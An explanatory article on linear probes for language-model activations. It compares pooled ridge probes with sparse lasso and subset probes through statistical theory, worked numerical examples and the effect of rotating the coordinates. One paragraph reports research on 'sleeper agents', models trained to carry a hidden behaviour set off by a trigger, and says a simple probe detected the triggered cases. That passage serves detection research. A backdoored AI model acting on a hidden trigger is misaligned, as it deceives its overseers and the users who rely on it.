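# Whether linear probes should pool many weak features or select a few units

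## What is a linear probe, and what is the choice between pooling and selecting?

A linear probe is a simple statistical model that predicts a property from the internal state of a neural network. To build one, a researcher runs the network on inputs with known labels, such as true and false statements, records the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output), and fits a weighted sum of them to the labels. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a typical probe that Bürger and colleagues trained on the activations of Llama-3-8B, a small open language model. After some preprocessing, the probe separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy on a test set of unambiguous cases.

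The network computes thousands of such numbers at every layer, and the researcher has to decide how many to include in the sum. A pooled probe gives every number a weight, mostly a small one, while a sparse probe keeps a few numbers and sets the other weights to zero. The two probes may score about the same on a task while using quite different parts of the network.

### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

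Today's large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream: each layer reads it and adds something to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, the stream $h$ after layer $\ell$ is

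$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention part moves information between tokens. The MLP part (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network) then transforms each token's vector on its own, starting from $h'_\ell$, the stream with attention's contribution already in it. In its classic form it works in two steps:

$$a = \sigma(W_1 h' + b_1), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(h') = W_2\, a + b_2$$

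The matrix $W_1$ maps the stream into a much larger space, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately, and $W_2$ maps the result back. Each coordinate of $a$ is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. A "unit" can be a neuron, a single coordinate of the residual stream, or a latent of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few of many learned directions.

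In many newer models, the MLP layers are gated, meaning each neuron's output is the product of two numbers, so it is less obvious what to record. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tried both the raw gate activation and a measure of how much each neuron adds to the residual stream relative to the whole layer's output. The choice hardly affected prediction, with scores differing by less than 0.003 in almost all cases on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

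### From labelled examples to weights

The first step in building a probe is to label examples. To detect hallucinations, which are answers that sound plausible but are wrong, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, had models answer trivia questions several times each. They marked every answer as right or wrong, assembled a balanced set, and recorded the neurons' contributions on the answer tokens. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, instead read only the last token of each prompt, so that the relevant text always came before it. Another option is to average activations over a span of tokens, which is separate from pooling over units.

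The negative examples need as much thought as the positive ones. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians. If the negatives are all names of other people, the probe cannot distinguish a unit that responds to politicians from one that responds to anything political. If they are random words, it cannot distinguish a politician unit from one that responds to any person.

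Suppose now that there are $n$ examples, each with an activation vector $a_i$ and a label $y_i$ of 1 or 0. A logistic-regression probe turns the weighted sum into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a_i + b)}}$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight per unit, and $b$ is a constant. Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that make the logistic loss small:

$$L(w,b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl( y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \bigr)$$

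$L$ is large for a confident wrong prediction and close to zero for a confident right one. Minimising $L$ alone is risky because, when a layer has at least as many units as there are examples, some set of weights will reproduce any labels, even random ones, barring coincidences in the data. The researcher therefore also restricts the weights, and the form of that restriction determines whether the probe pools or selects.

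### The two recipes

$$\text{Pooled (ridge):}\quad \min_{w,b}\; L(w,b) + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

$$\text{Sparse (lasso):}\quad \min_{w,b}\; L(w,b) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

$$\text{Sparse (hard limit):}\quad \min_{w,b}\; L(w,b)\;\; \text{with at most } k \text{ non-zero } w_j$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ridge and lasso have almost the same formula, but they treat small weights differently. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008), a review of the lasso, which Robert Tibshirani proposed in 1996, explains the difference by how hard each penalty pushes a weight towards zero. Ridge pushes in proportion to the weight's size, so the push fades as the weight shrinks and the weight never quite reaches zero. The lasso pushes every non-zero weight equally hard, so a unit stays out of the probe unless giving it a weight would reduce the loss faster than $\lambda$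 raises the penalty. If one starts with a penalty so heavy that every weight is zero and then relaxes it, all the ridge weights become non-zero at once, while the lasso weights enter one at a time.

Both penalties depend on the scale of the units, since a unit with large raw activations needs only a small weight and so is penalized less. Vankadaru and colleagues therefore rescale every neuron to zero mean and unit variance before fitting.

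A hard limit of $k$ units is the most literal form of selection and by far the hardest to compute. Choosing 10 neurons out of 10,000 allows about $3 \times 10^{33}$ subsets. Gurnee and colleagues solve the problem exactly for small $k$ with a specialised algorithm. For larger $k$, they train a series of probes, each time dropping the units with the smallest weights. Faster methods score each neuron separately, for example by the gap between its average activations in the two classes, and keep the top $k$. These neurons can all carry the same information, a problem the lasso has some chance of avoiding because it fits the weights jointly. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017) points out that the lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps, whereas best-subset selection fits the chosen variables without shrinkage. Gurnee and colleagues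 retrain an ordinary logistic probe on the $k$ neurons after picking them.

Published work uses both approaches, sometimes within one study. Gao and colleagues fitted a lasso probe and called the neurons it kept "H-Neurons", typically under 0.1% of the total. Kantamneni and colleagues used a ridge penalty on raw activations. For sparse autoencoder latents, they first kept only those whose averages differed most between the classes, then used a lasso penalty.

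The disagreement behind these two approaches is older than language models. Neuroscientists distinguished local coding, in which one neuron responds to one very specific stimulus (pictures of Jennifer Aniston, in a famous case), from sparse coding, in which a subset of neurons represents the stimulus, and population coding, in which the responses of a whole region matter. Gurnee and colleagues explicitly draw the parallel with language models. The pooled probe also has a direct ancestor in multi-voxel pattern analysis, which applies a linear classifier to many voxels of a brain scan at once. Keller and Eisenmann call linear probing "essentially equivalent" to it. Each voxel averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers can't select single neurons from a scan, whereas they can read every neuron in a language model with open weights.

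### The difference-of-means probe

The simplest pooled probe needs no training loop at all. Take the average activation vector of the positive examples, subtract that of the negative examples, and use the result as the weights:

$$w = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

Each unit's weight is the difference between its average values in the two classes, and the decision threshold usually lies halfway between the two projected class averages. Because this method has no penalty to tune, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses it to check whether the ridge penalty in a logistic probe helps or hinders.

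This simple formula doesn't account for how units vary together. If two neurons always rise and fall together, it counts the same evidence twice. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) presents both this formula and a corrected version, which multiplies the difference between the class means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+} - \mu_{-})$. Logistic regression instead accounts for the overlap by fitting all the weights together.

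The plain difference is crude but can work very well. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to have a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The experimenters took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and computed the difference between the model's activations when it was followed by "yes" and when it was followed by "no". Projecting the activations for new inputs onto that direction separated triggered from untriggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, although the question-and-answer pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

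### How to score a probe

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the probe gives a randomly drawn positive example a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC needs no decision threshold, and a probe can't raise it by always predicting the more common class. When Vankadaru and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct medical questions, about 21% of its answers were hallucinations. A detector that classified every answer as correct would have had an accuracy of about 79% but an AUROC of 0.5.

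There is a direct link between AUROC and the distance between the classes. Suppose that the scores follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in each class, and that the two means lie $s$ apart. Draw one positive and one negative example independently. The difference between their scores has mean $s$ and variance 2, so the chance that it is above zero is

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

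where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A separation of $s = 0.05$ gives 0.514, $s = 1$ gives 0.760, and $s = 3.16$ gives 0.987. The formula holds for a single unit's activation as well as for a whole probe's score, and it conveys how weak a weak feature can be: with $s = 0.05$, the unit ranks 514 pairs in a thousand correctly, where a coin would manage 500.

Vankadaru and colleagues rank individual neurons by AUROC or 1 − AUROC, whichever is larger, because a neuron that becomes less active during hallucinations is as informative as one that becomes more active. On a finite sample, taking the larger value gives even a useless neuron a score slightly above 0.5.

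### What a researcher may want from a probe

A researcher may want a probe only to predict well, as with a monitor that flags likely hallucinations. A researcher may also want to know which units carry the property, or to find a direction that the model itself uses, so that changing the activations along it changes what the model does. A method may serve one of these aims and fail another. For example, a pooled probe can predict very well without singling out any unit, and a sparse probe can select ten neurons that predict well but that the model's later layers don't use.

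The features a probe relies on can depend on the strength of its penalty, $\lambda$. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) leaves a logistic probe out of its main analysis for this reason, not because of its accuracy. Identifying a single set of features would have required an arbitrary choice of $\lambda$.

Whether the model uses a direction is a causal question, and prediction scores cannot answer it. Researchers test it with an intervention. In amnesic probing, as Barez and colleagues describe it, one removes from an activation vector $h$ whatever lies along the probe's direction $w$,

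$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and then lets the model carry on. If its performance on a task drops, the removed component probably mattered, though an imprecise erasure can damage other information as well. If nothing changes, the case stays open, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Vankadaru and colleagues ran interventions of a different kind, pushing activations along directions and in neurons associated with hallucination. Their probes had detected hallucinations with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.86, and the pushing still gave no reliable control over them.

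### Held-out data and control tasks

A probe with enough units can fit any labels, so its score on the training examples is almost meaningless, and researchers score it on examples that weren't used in training. Kantamneni and colleagues try ten settings for each method, choose among them using validation data, and report the result on a separate test set of at least 100 examples. With sparse probes, researchers also need to choose the units using only the training data, because choosing them using the test labels would inflate the test score.

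A probe can score well on held-out data by memorising a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with probes that predicted parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, a recurrent language model. They built a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and giving every occurrence of the word that tag. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so the memorising carries over to held-out data. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

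| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes score almost the same on the real task, but the MLP probe could have reached nearly that score by memorising. This is a large part of the argument for linear probes, although the linear probe also memorised a lot, scoring 71.2% on random tags.

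*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes this design because it gives a word like "love" the same label everywhere, although the word can be a noun or a verb. The control may therefore be a rather trivial task that little resembles real language. Later researchers have kept the idea of a control but designed it to test for the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early positions than from late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC margin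 of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* compares its probes with a classifier that uses only surface features of the prompt, which is a harder baseline to beat than chance. Its best activation probe peaks at 0.97, which is 17 points above that baseline and 47 points above chance.

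## When does statistics favour many weak features over a few strong ones?

A probe's weights come from a limited number of labelled examples, so every weight has some estimation error. A pooled probe adds up the errors of thousands of units along with their signal. A sparse probe avoids most of the errors but loses any signal in the units it drops. Which probe is more accurate depends mainly on how the signal is spread over the units and how many examples there are per unit.

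### What each penalty does to one weight

The penalties are easiest to compare when the units are uncorrelated and on the same scale, because one can then work out each weight separately. Write $\hat w$ for the weight a unit would get without any penalty. With squared-error loss, a penalized fit minimises $(w-\hat w)^2$ plus the penalty on $w$, and the solutions are

$$\text{Ridge:}\quad w = \frac{\hat w}{1+\lambda} \qquad\qquad \text{Lasso:}\quad w = \operatorname{sign}(\hat w)\,\max\!\left(|\hat w| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right)$$

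Ridge multiplies every weight by the same constant below one. The lasso subtracts a constant from each weight's size and sets the weight to zero if nothing is left, which is called soft thresholding. With $\lambda = 1$, both penalties shrink a weight of 1 to 0.5, but ridge shrinks a weight of 0.05 to 0.025, while the lasso sets it to zero. A hard limit of $k$ units leaves the $k$ largest weights unchanged and drops the others.

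When units are correlated, the best value of each weight depends on the others, so these formulas no longer give the answer in one step. Algorithms for finding the weights still use them, though. Rosasco's *Sparsity Based Regularization* describes a standard way to compute the lasso. The algorithm moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the prediction error, applies soft thresholding, and repeats both steps until the weights settle.

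If the units are uncorrelated in the training data and have equal variance, changing the strength of a ridge penalty only multiplies all the weights by a constant. This rescales the probe's scores without changing their order, so it has no effect on AUROC, which depends only on the order. The probe ranks examples exactly as the difference-of-means probe does. A stronger lasso penalty, however, removes units and changes the ranking.

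### The beliefs behind the penalties

One can also read each penalty as a belief about the weights before seeing any data, which Bayesian statisticians call a prior. The ridge solution is the most probable set of weights under a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior centred on zero. If the true weights have variance $\tau^2$ and the estimates have error variance $\sigma^2$, the best guess for a weight is

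$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,\hat w$$

which is the ridge formula with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. The noisier the estimates are relative to the true effects, the more one should shrink them. A Gaussian prior expects many effects of similar, modest size and treats a weight twenty standard deviations from zero as practically impossible.

The lasso corresponds to a Laplace prior, with density proportional to $e^{-|w|/b}$. This prior has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than the Gaussian, so under it most effects are likely to be tiny and a few large. But *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2021) points out that it gives zero probability to truly sparse models, in which some effects are exactly zero. The lasso still produces zeros because it reports the most probable value of each weight, which the sharp peak often pulls to zero.

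A spike-and-slab prior does allow exact zeros:

$$w_j = 0 \;\text{ with probability } 1-q, \qquad w_j \sim N(0,\tau^2) \;\text{ with probability } q$$

The number $q$ is the expected share of units that matter, and $\tau^2$ controls how large their weights are. Setting $q=1$ gives ridge regression. A very small $q$ with a large $\tau^2$ describes a property that only a few units encode.

### An example with 4,000 units

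Suppose a layer has 4,000 units, each with independent noise of variance 1, and a researcher has 500 labelled examples per class. In case A, the average activation of every unit differs by 0.05 between the classes. In case B, ten units differ by 1 and the other 3,990 don't differ at all. The total squared separation is the same in both cases:

$$4{,}000 \times 0.05^2 = 10 \times 1^2 = 10$$

An ideal probe would weight each unit in proportion to its true separation. Its scores would separate the classes by $\sqrt{10} = 3.16$ standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.987.

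The researcher has to estimate the weights. Each class average has an error variance of 1/500, so the difference between two averages has an error variance of 2/500 = 0.004 and a standard error of 0.063. A difference-of-means probe uses these noisy differences as its weights. On average the errors cancel out of the gap between the class scores, which stays at about 10. They don't cancel out of the spread of the scores, because every error, positive or negative, makes the weight vector longer. The expected squared length of the weight vector is 10 from the signal plus 4,000 × 0.004 = 16 from the errors. The separation is therefore about

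$$s = \frac{10}{\sqrt{10 + 2\cdot 4{,}000/500}} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{26}} = 1.96$$

and the AUROC about 0.92. Because only the total squared separation enters the formula, the pooled probe does equally well in both cases. The result agrees with a theorem of Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, which gives an error rate of about 16% for this setting.

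Selection works very differently in the two cases. In case B, a strong unit's expected z-score (its separation divided by the standard error) is 1/0.063 = 15.8, while the largest z-score among the 3,990 useless units is usually below 4. Keeping the ten units with the highest z-scores therefore selects exactly the ten strong ones, and the AUROC is about 0.99.

In case A, a unit's expected z-score is only 0.79. About 21% of the estimated weights have the wrong sign, and the units that look best do so mostly by chance. Keeping the top 50 gives a separation of about $0.05 \times \sqrt{50} = 0.35$ and an AUROC of about 0.60. Selecting units more accurately wouldn't help, since all the units are equally useful and any 50 of them account for just over 1% of the squared separation. A probe with perfect weights would need about 1,540 units to match the noisy probe over all 4,000.

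Soft thresholding lies between the two extremes. The table gives the expected AUROC and, in brackets, the approximate number of units kept.

| Probe | Case A: 4,000 weak units | Case B: 10 strong units |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect weights | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Difference of means, all units | 0.92 (4,000) | 0.92 (4,000) |
| Soft threshold at 1 standard error | 0.86 (1,800) | 0.98 (1,300) |
| Soft threshold at 2 standard errors | 0.71 (460) | 0.99 (190) |
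| Soft threshold at 3 standard errors | 0.58 (55) | 0.99 (21) |
| Best-looking units only | 0.60 (50) | 0.99 (10) |

Even a mild threshold recovers most of the loss in case B, where the exact setting matters little. Raising the threshold always makes the probe worse in case A.

The priors lead to the same conclusion. In case A, a Gaussian prior with variance 0.0025 fits, and the best guess is 0.38 times each estimated weight. In case B, suppose the researcher uses a spike-and-slab prior with $q = 10/4{,}000$ and a slab variance of 1. An estimated weight of 0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero, but the probability that the unit matters is only about 2%, because several useless units will have estimates that large by chance. At 0.3, the probability is about 92%. Weights near 1 need almost no shrinkage. The best rule in case B is therefore to set small estimated weights to zero and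 leave the rest almost unchanged, which is closer to a hard limit than to the lasso.

More examples help the pooled probe because they reduce the error term. Its AUROC rises from 0.71 with 50 examples per class to 0.98 with 5,000. In case A, the top 50 units reach only about 0.60 even with 5,000 examples per class.

### How useless units add up

Fisher's rule, which multiplies the difference in means by the inverse covariance matrix, is optimal when the means and covariances are known. But with more units than examples, one cannot estimate the covariance matrix well enough to invert it. As *Sequential Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions Using Individual Discriminant Functions* (2022) recounts, Bickel and Levina proved in 2004 that the error rate of Fisher's rule tends to 50% as the ratio of features to examples grows without limit. They recommended an "independence rule" that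 ignores correlations between features and weights each one by its difference in means divided by its variance. If the units are rescaled to equal variance, this rule is the difference-of-means probe.

Fan and Fan showed that the independence rule can also do no better than random guessing, because the error term in the formula above grows with every added unit, useful or not. Adding useless units to case B until there are 400,000 in total reduces the separation to $10/\sqrt{10 + 1{,}600} = 0.25$ and the AUROC to 0.57. Selecting the top ten units would still find the ten good ones.

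Fan and Fan simulated 4,500 features with correlated noise, and only about 90 of the features carried any signal. They trained the independence rule on 30 examples per class. With all the features, it misclassified 25% of test examples. With the best number of top-ranked features, it misclassified 1.3%. Their automatic method for choosing that number kept about 30 features on average and misclassified 1.5%. It left out many features that carried signal, because a faint feature can add more noise than signal.

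Their formula for the best number of features makes the trade-off explicit. Let $d_j$ be the separation of the $j$-th strongest unit and $n_c$ the number of examples per class. With independent noise, the squared separation of a difference-of-means probe on the $m$ strongest units is approximately

$$\frac{\left(\sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j^2\right)^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j^2 + 2m/n_c}$$

In case A, this expression grows in proportion to $m$, so one should keep every unit. In case B, it peaks at ten units. Now suppose the two cases are mixed, with ten units that have a separation of 1 and 3,990 that have a separation of 0.05. The ten strong units alone give 9.960. Adding one weak unit lowers the value slightly, to 9.959, but adding all 3,990 raises it to 11.1. A procedure that adds units one at a time and stops when the next one doesn't help would stop at ten and miss the higher value.

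### Features that are both rare and weak

Case B is easy because its ten units are strong. Donoho and Jin (2008), in *Feature Selection by Higher Criticism Thresholding*, studied the harder problem in which the useful features are few and each is weak. They had in mind instruments such as gene chips, which measure thousands of quantities on a few dozen patients. In a typical example, 100 of 10,000 features are useful, with expected z-scores between 2 and 4. By comparison, the expected z-score is 0.79 for the units in case A and 15.8 for the strong units in case B.

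Their theory assumes that the number of features $p$ grows much faster than the number of examples. A fraction $p^{-\beta}$ of the features is useful, so a larger $\beta$ means rarer features. Each useful feature has an expected z-score of $\sqrt{2r\log p}$, so a larger $r$ means stronger ones. If features are selected by a threshold, the classifier's error rate tends to zero when $r$ exceeds a boundary that depends on $\beta$. When $\beta$ is at most 1/2, the boundary is zero, so even very weak features are enough. The boundary is $\beta - \tfrac{1}{2}$ for $\beta$ between 1/2 and 3/4, and $\left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2$ for larger $\beta$. Below the boundary, the classifier does no better than chance even with the best possible threshold. If 100 of 10,000 features are useful, then $\beta = 1/2$ and the boundary is zero. If only ten are useful, then $\beta = 3/4$ and they need an expected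 z-score of about 2.1. These figures are rough because they apply a limit theorem to a finite number of features.

A classifier can succeed in this setting even when many of the features it selects are useless. With ten useful features out of 10,000, the share of selected features that are useless at the best threshold tends to zero only if the expected z-score is above about 3.7. At 2.7, classification succeeds in the limit, but about 44% of the selected features are useless. If the useful features are slightly more common and weaker, nearly all the selected features can be useless. The classifier still works because the useful features all push its score in the right direction, while the useless ones push it in random directions and largely cancel out.

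A sparse probe's accuracy on held-out data is therefore weak evidence that it has found the right neurons. Trying to ensure that a probe selects only the right neurons can also make its predictions much worse. Donoho and Jin calculated that a rule limiting the share of false selections misses essentially all the useful features when they are weak. Their alternative, "higher criticism", sets the threshold where the number of large z-scores most clearly exceeds what chance would produce, and it accepts many false selections when the signal is weak. *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features* (2011) compared it with another natural threshold and found the two nearly identical whenever the useful features can be identified.

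### When every feature has a small effect

*High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (Dobriban and Wager, 2015) gives the relevant theory for signals like case A, under a "random-effects" hypothesis that every feature has a small, independent, random effect on the outcome. Dobriban and Wager wanted to explain why dense ridge-penalized methods often do well in practice. For example, classifiers that weight every word in the dictionary reliably sort documents even when words far outnumber documents. In a 2014 comparison of prediction algorithms in bioinformatics, ridge regression was one of the two best methods and did better than the lasso.

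They calculated the error of ridge methods as the numbers of features and examples grow in a fixed ratio $\gamma$, the number of features per example. For ridge regression, the best penalty is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\gamma}{\alpha^2}$$

where $\alpha^2$ is the total signal strength and the noise has variance 1. The optimal penalty is heavier when there are more features per example or the signal is weaker. For classification, they studied Fisher's rule with a ridge term added to the covariance matrix. If the features are independent with equal variance, its loss of accuracy has two separate sources, the errors in the class means and the errors in the covariance matrix. An infinitely strong penalty removes the second source by turning the rule into a difference-of-means probe. In the 4,000-unit example, their formulas give an AUROC of 0.92 for the infinite penalty and about 0.885 for a penalty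 close to zero, which wastes effort correcting for correlations that arose by chance. With correlated features, a moderate penalty can do better than either.

Good prediction in this setting doesn't mean that the weights are right. For ridge regression with as many features as examples, Dobriban and Wager proved that

$$(\text{prediction error}) \times (\text{error in the weights}) \ge \alpha^2$$

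whatever the correlations between the features, where both errors are mean squared errors. When features are highly correlated, many different sets of weights make nearly the same predictions. It is then easy to predict and hard to tell which weights are the true ones. Lower correlation makes the weights easier to recover but the predictions worse.

Ridge regression can also predict a dense signal poorly. With four independent features per example and a very strong signal, it explains only about a quarter of the variance in new data, even when optimally tuned.

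### The bet on sparsity

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman gave an argument for choosing a sparse method anyway, called the "bet on sparsity". Gelman (2013) quotes Tibshirani's statement of it. An L1 penalty can estimate the parameters efficiently if the true model is sparse in some basis, but no method can recover a dense model without a large amount of data per parameter, so one might as well use the method that works in the sparse case.

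Gelman asks what the principle means in fields such as social science, where he believes no coefficient is exactly zero. The 4,000-unit example partly answers this. In case A, the bet's premise is correct, since a z-score of 0.79 is too small to establish any individual weight. But the pooled probe still predicts with an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.60 for the top 50 units, because prediction only requires the weighted sum to be roughly right, and thousands of poor estimates can add up to a good sum. The bet is therefore reasonable for a researcher who wants to recover the weights, but it can greatly reduce accuracy for one who only wants to predict.

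Giannone and colleagues tested the bet on sparsity with real data. They fitted a linear model with a spike-and-slab prior to six well-known economic datasets and estimated both the share of useful predictors, $q$, and the amount of shrinkage from the data. Estimating the two separately matters because a method that can't shrink coefficients can limit overfitting only by dropping variables, so it will find a sparse model almost regardless of whether the true model is sparse.

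Only one dataset, on murder rates in US states, clearly favoured a sparse model. Two favoured models that included all the predictors, and another contained little information either way. In the dataset on US industrial production, the most probable value of $q$ was about 0.23, or roughly 30 of the 130 predictors, but the data didn't identify which 30. Many different subsets fitted about equally well, and no predictor was consistently left out. Across the six applications, the full model also predicted new data better than sparse models did. The paper's subtitle, "The Illusion of Sparsity", refers to the false impression a researcher gives by reporting one sparse model and ignoring others that fit as well.

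Simulations by Giannone and colleagues supported this diagnosis. Each dataset had 200 observations and 100 predictors, of which 5, 10 or all 100 had an effect. When all 100 did, the lasso greatly underestimated how many mattered, because it set the many small coefficients to zero even though together they predicted a good deal. The spike-and-slab model generally recovered the true share of predictors with an effect, but when the predictors together explained only 5% of the variance, it also tended to select too few. A model may therefore select few variables because the data are weak, even if many variables have an effect.

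The evidence from Giannone and colleagues is not decisive for probes, because their datasets have between 16 and 284 candidate predictors, far fewer than a language model layer has neurons, and their estimates of $q$ assume that the non-zero coefficients follow a Gaussian distribution. They also cite more general practical advice from Abadie and Kasy, who found that selecting variables works well when effects are either zero or clearly different from zero, and that ridge works better when effect sizes vary smoothly.

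### The elastic net, and what the argument assumes

A researcher who doesn't know which case applies can combine the penalties. Zou and Hastie proposed the elastic net in 2005, noting that earlier comparisons of the lasso and ridge had found no overall winner. It minimises

$$L(w,b) + \lambda_1 \sum_j |w_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j w_j^2$$

For uncorrelated units and squared-error loss, the effect on one weight is soft thresholding followed by ridge shrinkage:

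$$w = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(\hat w)\,\max\!\left(|\hat w| - \lambda_1/2,\; 0\right)}{1+\lambda_2}$$

Dividing by $1+\lambda_2$ affects every unit equally, so it doesn't change the ranking of examples. In the 4,000-unit example, an elastic net would therefore have the same AUROC as a lasso with the same $\lambda_1$. The elastic net could do well in case A only if the researcher used validation data to choose $\lambda_1$ and the chosen value was close to zero. The ridge term matters when units are correlated, because it spreads weight over units that share a signal, whereas the lasso tends to keep one of them somewhat arbitrarily.

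The 4,000-unit calculation assumes that the noise is independent across units, which is why thousands of tiny separations can add up to a strong one. Noise that many units share doesn't average out in the same way, and ignoring correlations can greatly increase the error rate. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) gives an example in which the independence rule, which ignores correlations, has an error rate of 30.9%, while Fisher's rule, with known covariances, has an error rate of 6.7%.

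The comparison also assumes that the units are fixed in advance. Rotating the coordinates of case A so that one axis points along the difference between the class means keeps the noise independent but puts the whole difference on that axis. The 4,000 weak units become one unit with a separation of 3.16 and 3,999 useless ones. Giannone and colleagues note that one can always find such a rotation after seeing the data, so calling a signal sparse or dense is meaningful only in coordinates chosen beforehand.

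## What does distributed encoding mean, and does it depend on the coordinates used?

Researchers often say that a network encodes a property in a distributed way, meaning that a probe can read the property from many units, each carrying a small part of the signal. At least three different arrangements fit this description, and pooling doesn't suit all of them. The choice of axes also matters, and it affects ridge and the lasso differently.

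### Three kinds of distributed signal

Consider a layer with 4,096 units, each with independent noise of variance 1.

- **One direction.** The network computes a single quantity and writes 1/64 of it, with a plus or minus sign, into every unit. The quantity's average differs by 3.2 between the classes, so each unit's average differs by 0.05. The quantity also varies within each class, with variance 1.
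- **Independent cues.** Every unit responds to a different weak cue, such as an unusual name or a hedging word. Each unit's average again differs by 0.05, but nothing links the units.
- **Copies of one cue.** A single cue has a separation of 1 and a variance of 1, and every unit holds a copy of it with the unit's own noise added.

In all three cases, the best linear probe gives every unit a weight of the same size, so its weights don't distinguish the cases. The table shows the AUROC with perfect weights.

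| Signal | 1 unit | 10 units | All 4,096 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 0.514 | 0.544 | 0.945 |
| Independent cues | 0.514 | 0.544 | 0.988 |
| Copies of one cue | 0.691 | 0.750 | 0.760 |

A probe that keeps only ten units performs very badly when the encoding is a single direction or a set of independent cues. If the units are copies of the same signal, any ten do almost as well as the whole layer, because averaging ten already removes nearly all the noise and pooling the other 4,086 adds little. Which ten the probe keeps is then arbitrary, as it is when the lasso picks among correlated units.

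The single direction and the independent cues are harder to tell apart. The shared quantity doubles the variance along the direction, but it creates a correlation of only about 0.0002 between any two units, which is far too small to detect pair by pair. Editing the input is a more practical test. Removing an unusual name would change one unit if the cues were independent, whereas changing the shared quantity would change every unit.

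### The same signal on different axes

As in case A, a rotation can align the single direction with one axis. The direction is a unit vector $u$ with 4,096 entries of $\pm 1/\sqrt{4096} = \pm 1/64$. If a rotation $R$ has its first new axis along $u$, then the first coordinate of $Ra$ differs by 3.2 between the classes and the other 4,095 don't differ.

A ridge probe makes the same predictions in either set of coordinates. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, gives the proof for logistic regression. If one rotates the activations and the weights together, neither the score nor the penalty changes:

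$$(Rw)\cdot(Ra) = w\cdot a, \qquad \sum_j (Rw)_j^2 = \sum_j w_j^2$$

So if $w$ is the best set of weights for the original activations, $Rw$ is the best for the rotated ones, and every example gets the same score. The difference-of-means probe has this property too. The lasso doesn't, because it penalizes the sum of absolute weights, which depends on the axes. For a probe that points along $u$, this sum is $4{,}096/64 = 64$ in the original coordinates and 1 in the rotated ones, so the lasso penalizes the same probe 64 times as heavily in the original coordinates.

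Rotation invariance is a disadvantage when the coordinates line up with the signal. Ng proved that, in the worst case, any rotation-invariant method needs a number of examples at least proportional to the number of features, even if a single feature determines the label. For lasso-penalized logistic regression, the number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. In a simulation with 100 examples and one relevant feature, the ridge-penalized classifier's error rate approached 50% as Ng increased the number of features to 1,000, while the lasso's stayed low.

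More data reduces the cost but doesn't remove the gap. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, studied logistic regression with more examples than features, where the inputs are independent Gaussian variables and only $s$ of the $d$ features matter. They compared methods by excess risk, the amount by which a method's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss:

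$$\text{any rotation-invariant method: at least of order } \frac{d-1}{n}, \qquad \text{a method biased towards sparsity: at most of order } \frac{s\log d}{n}$$

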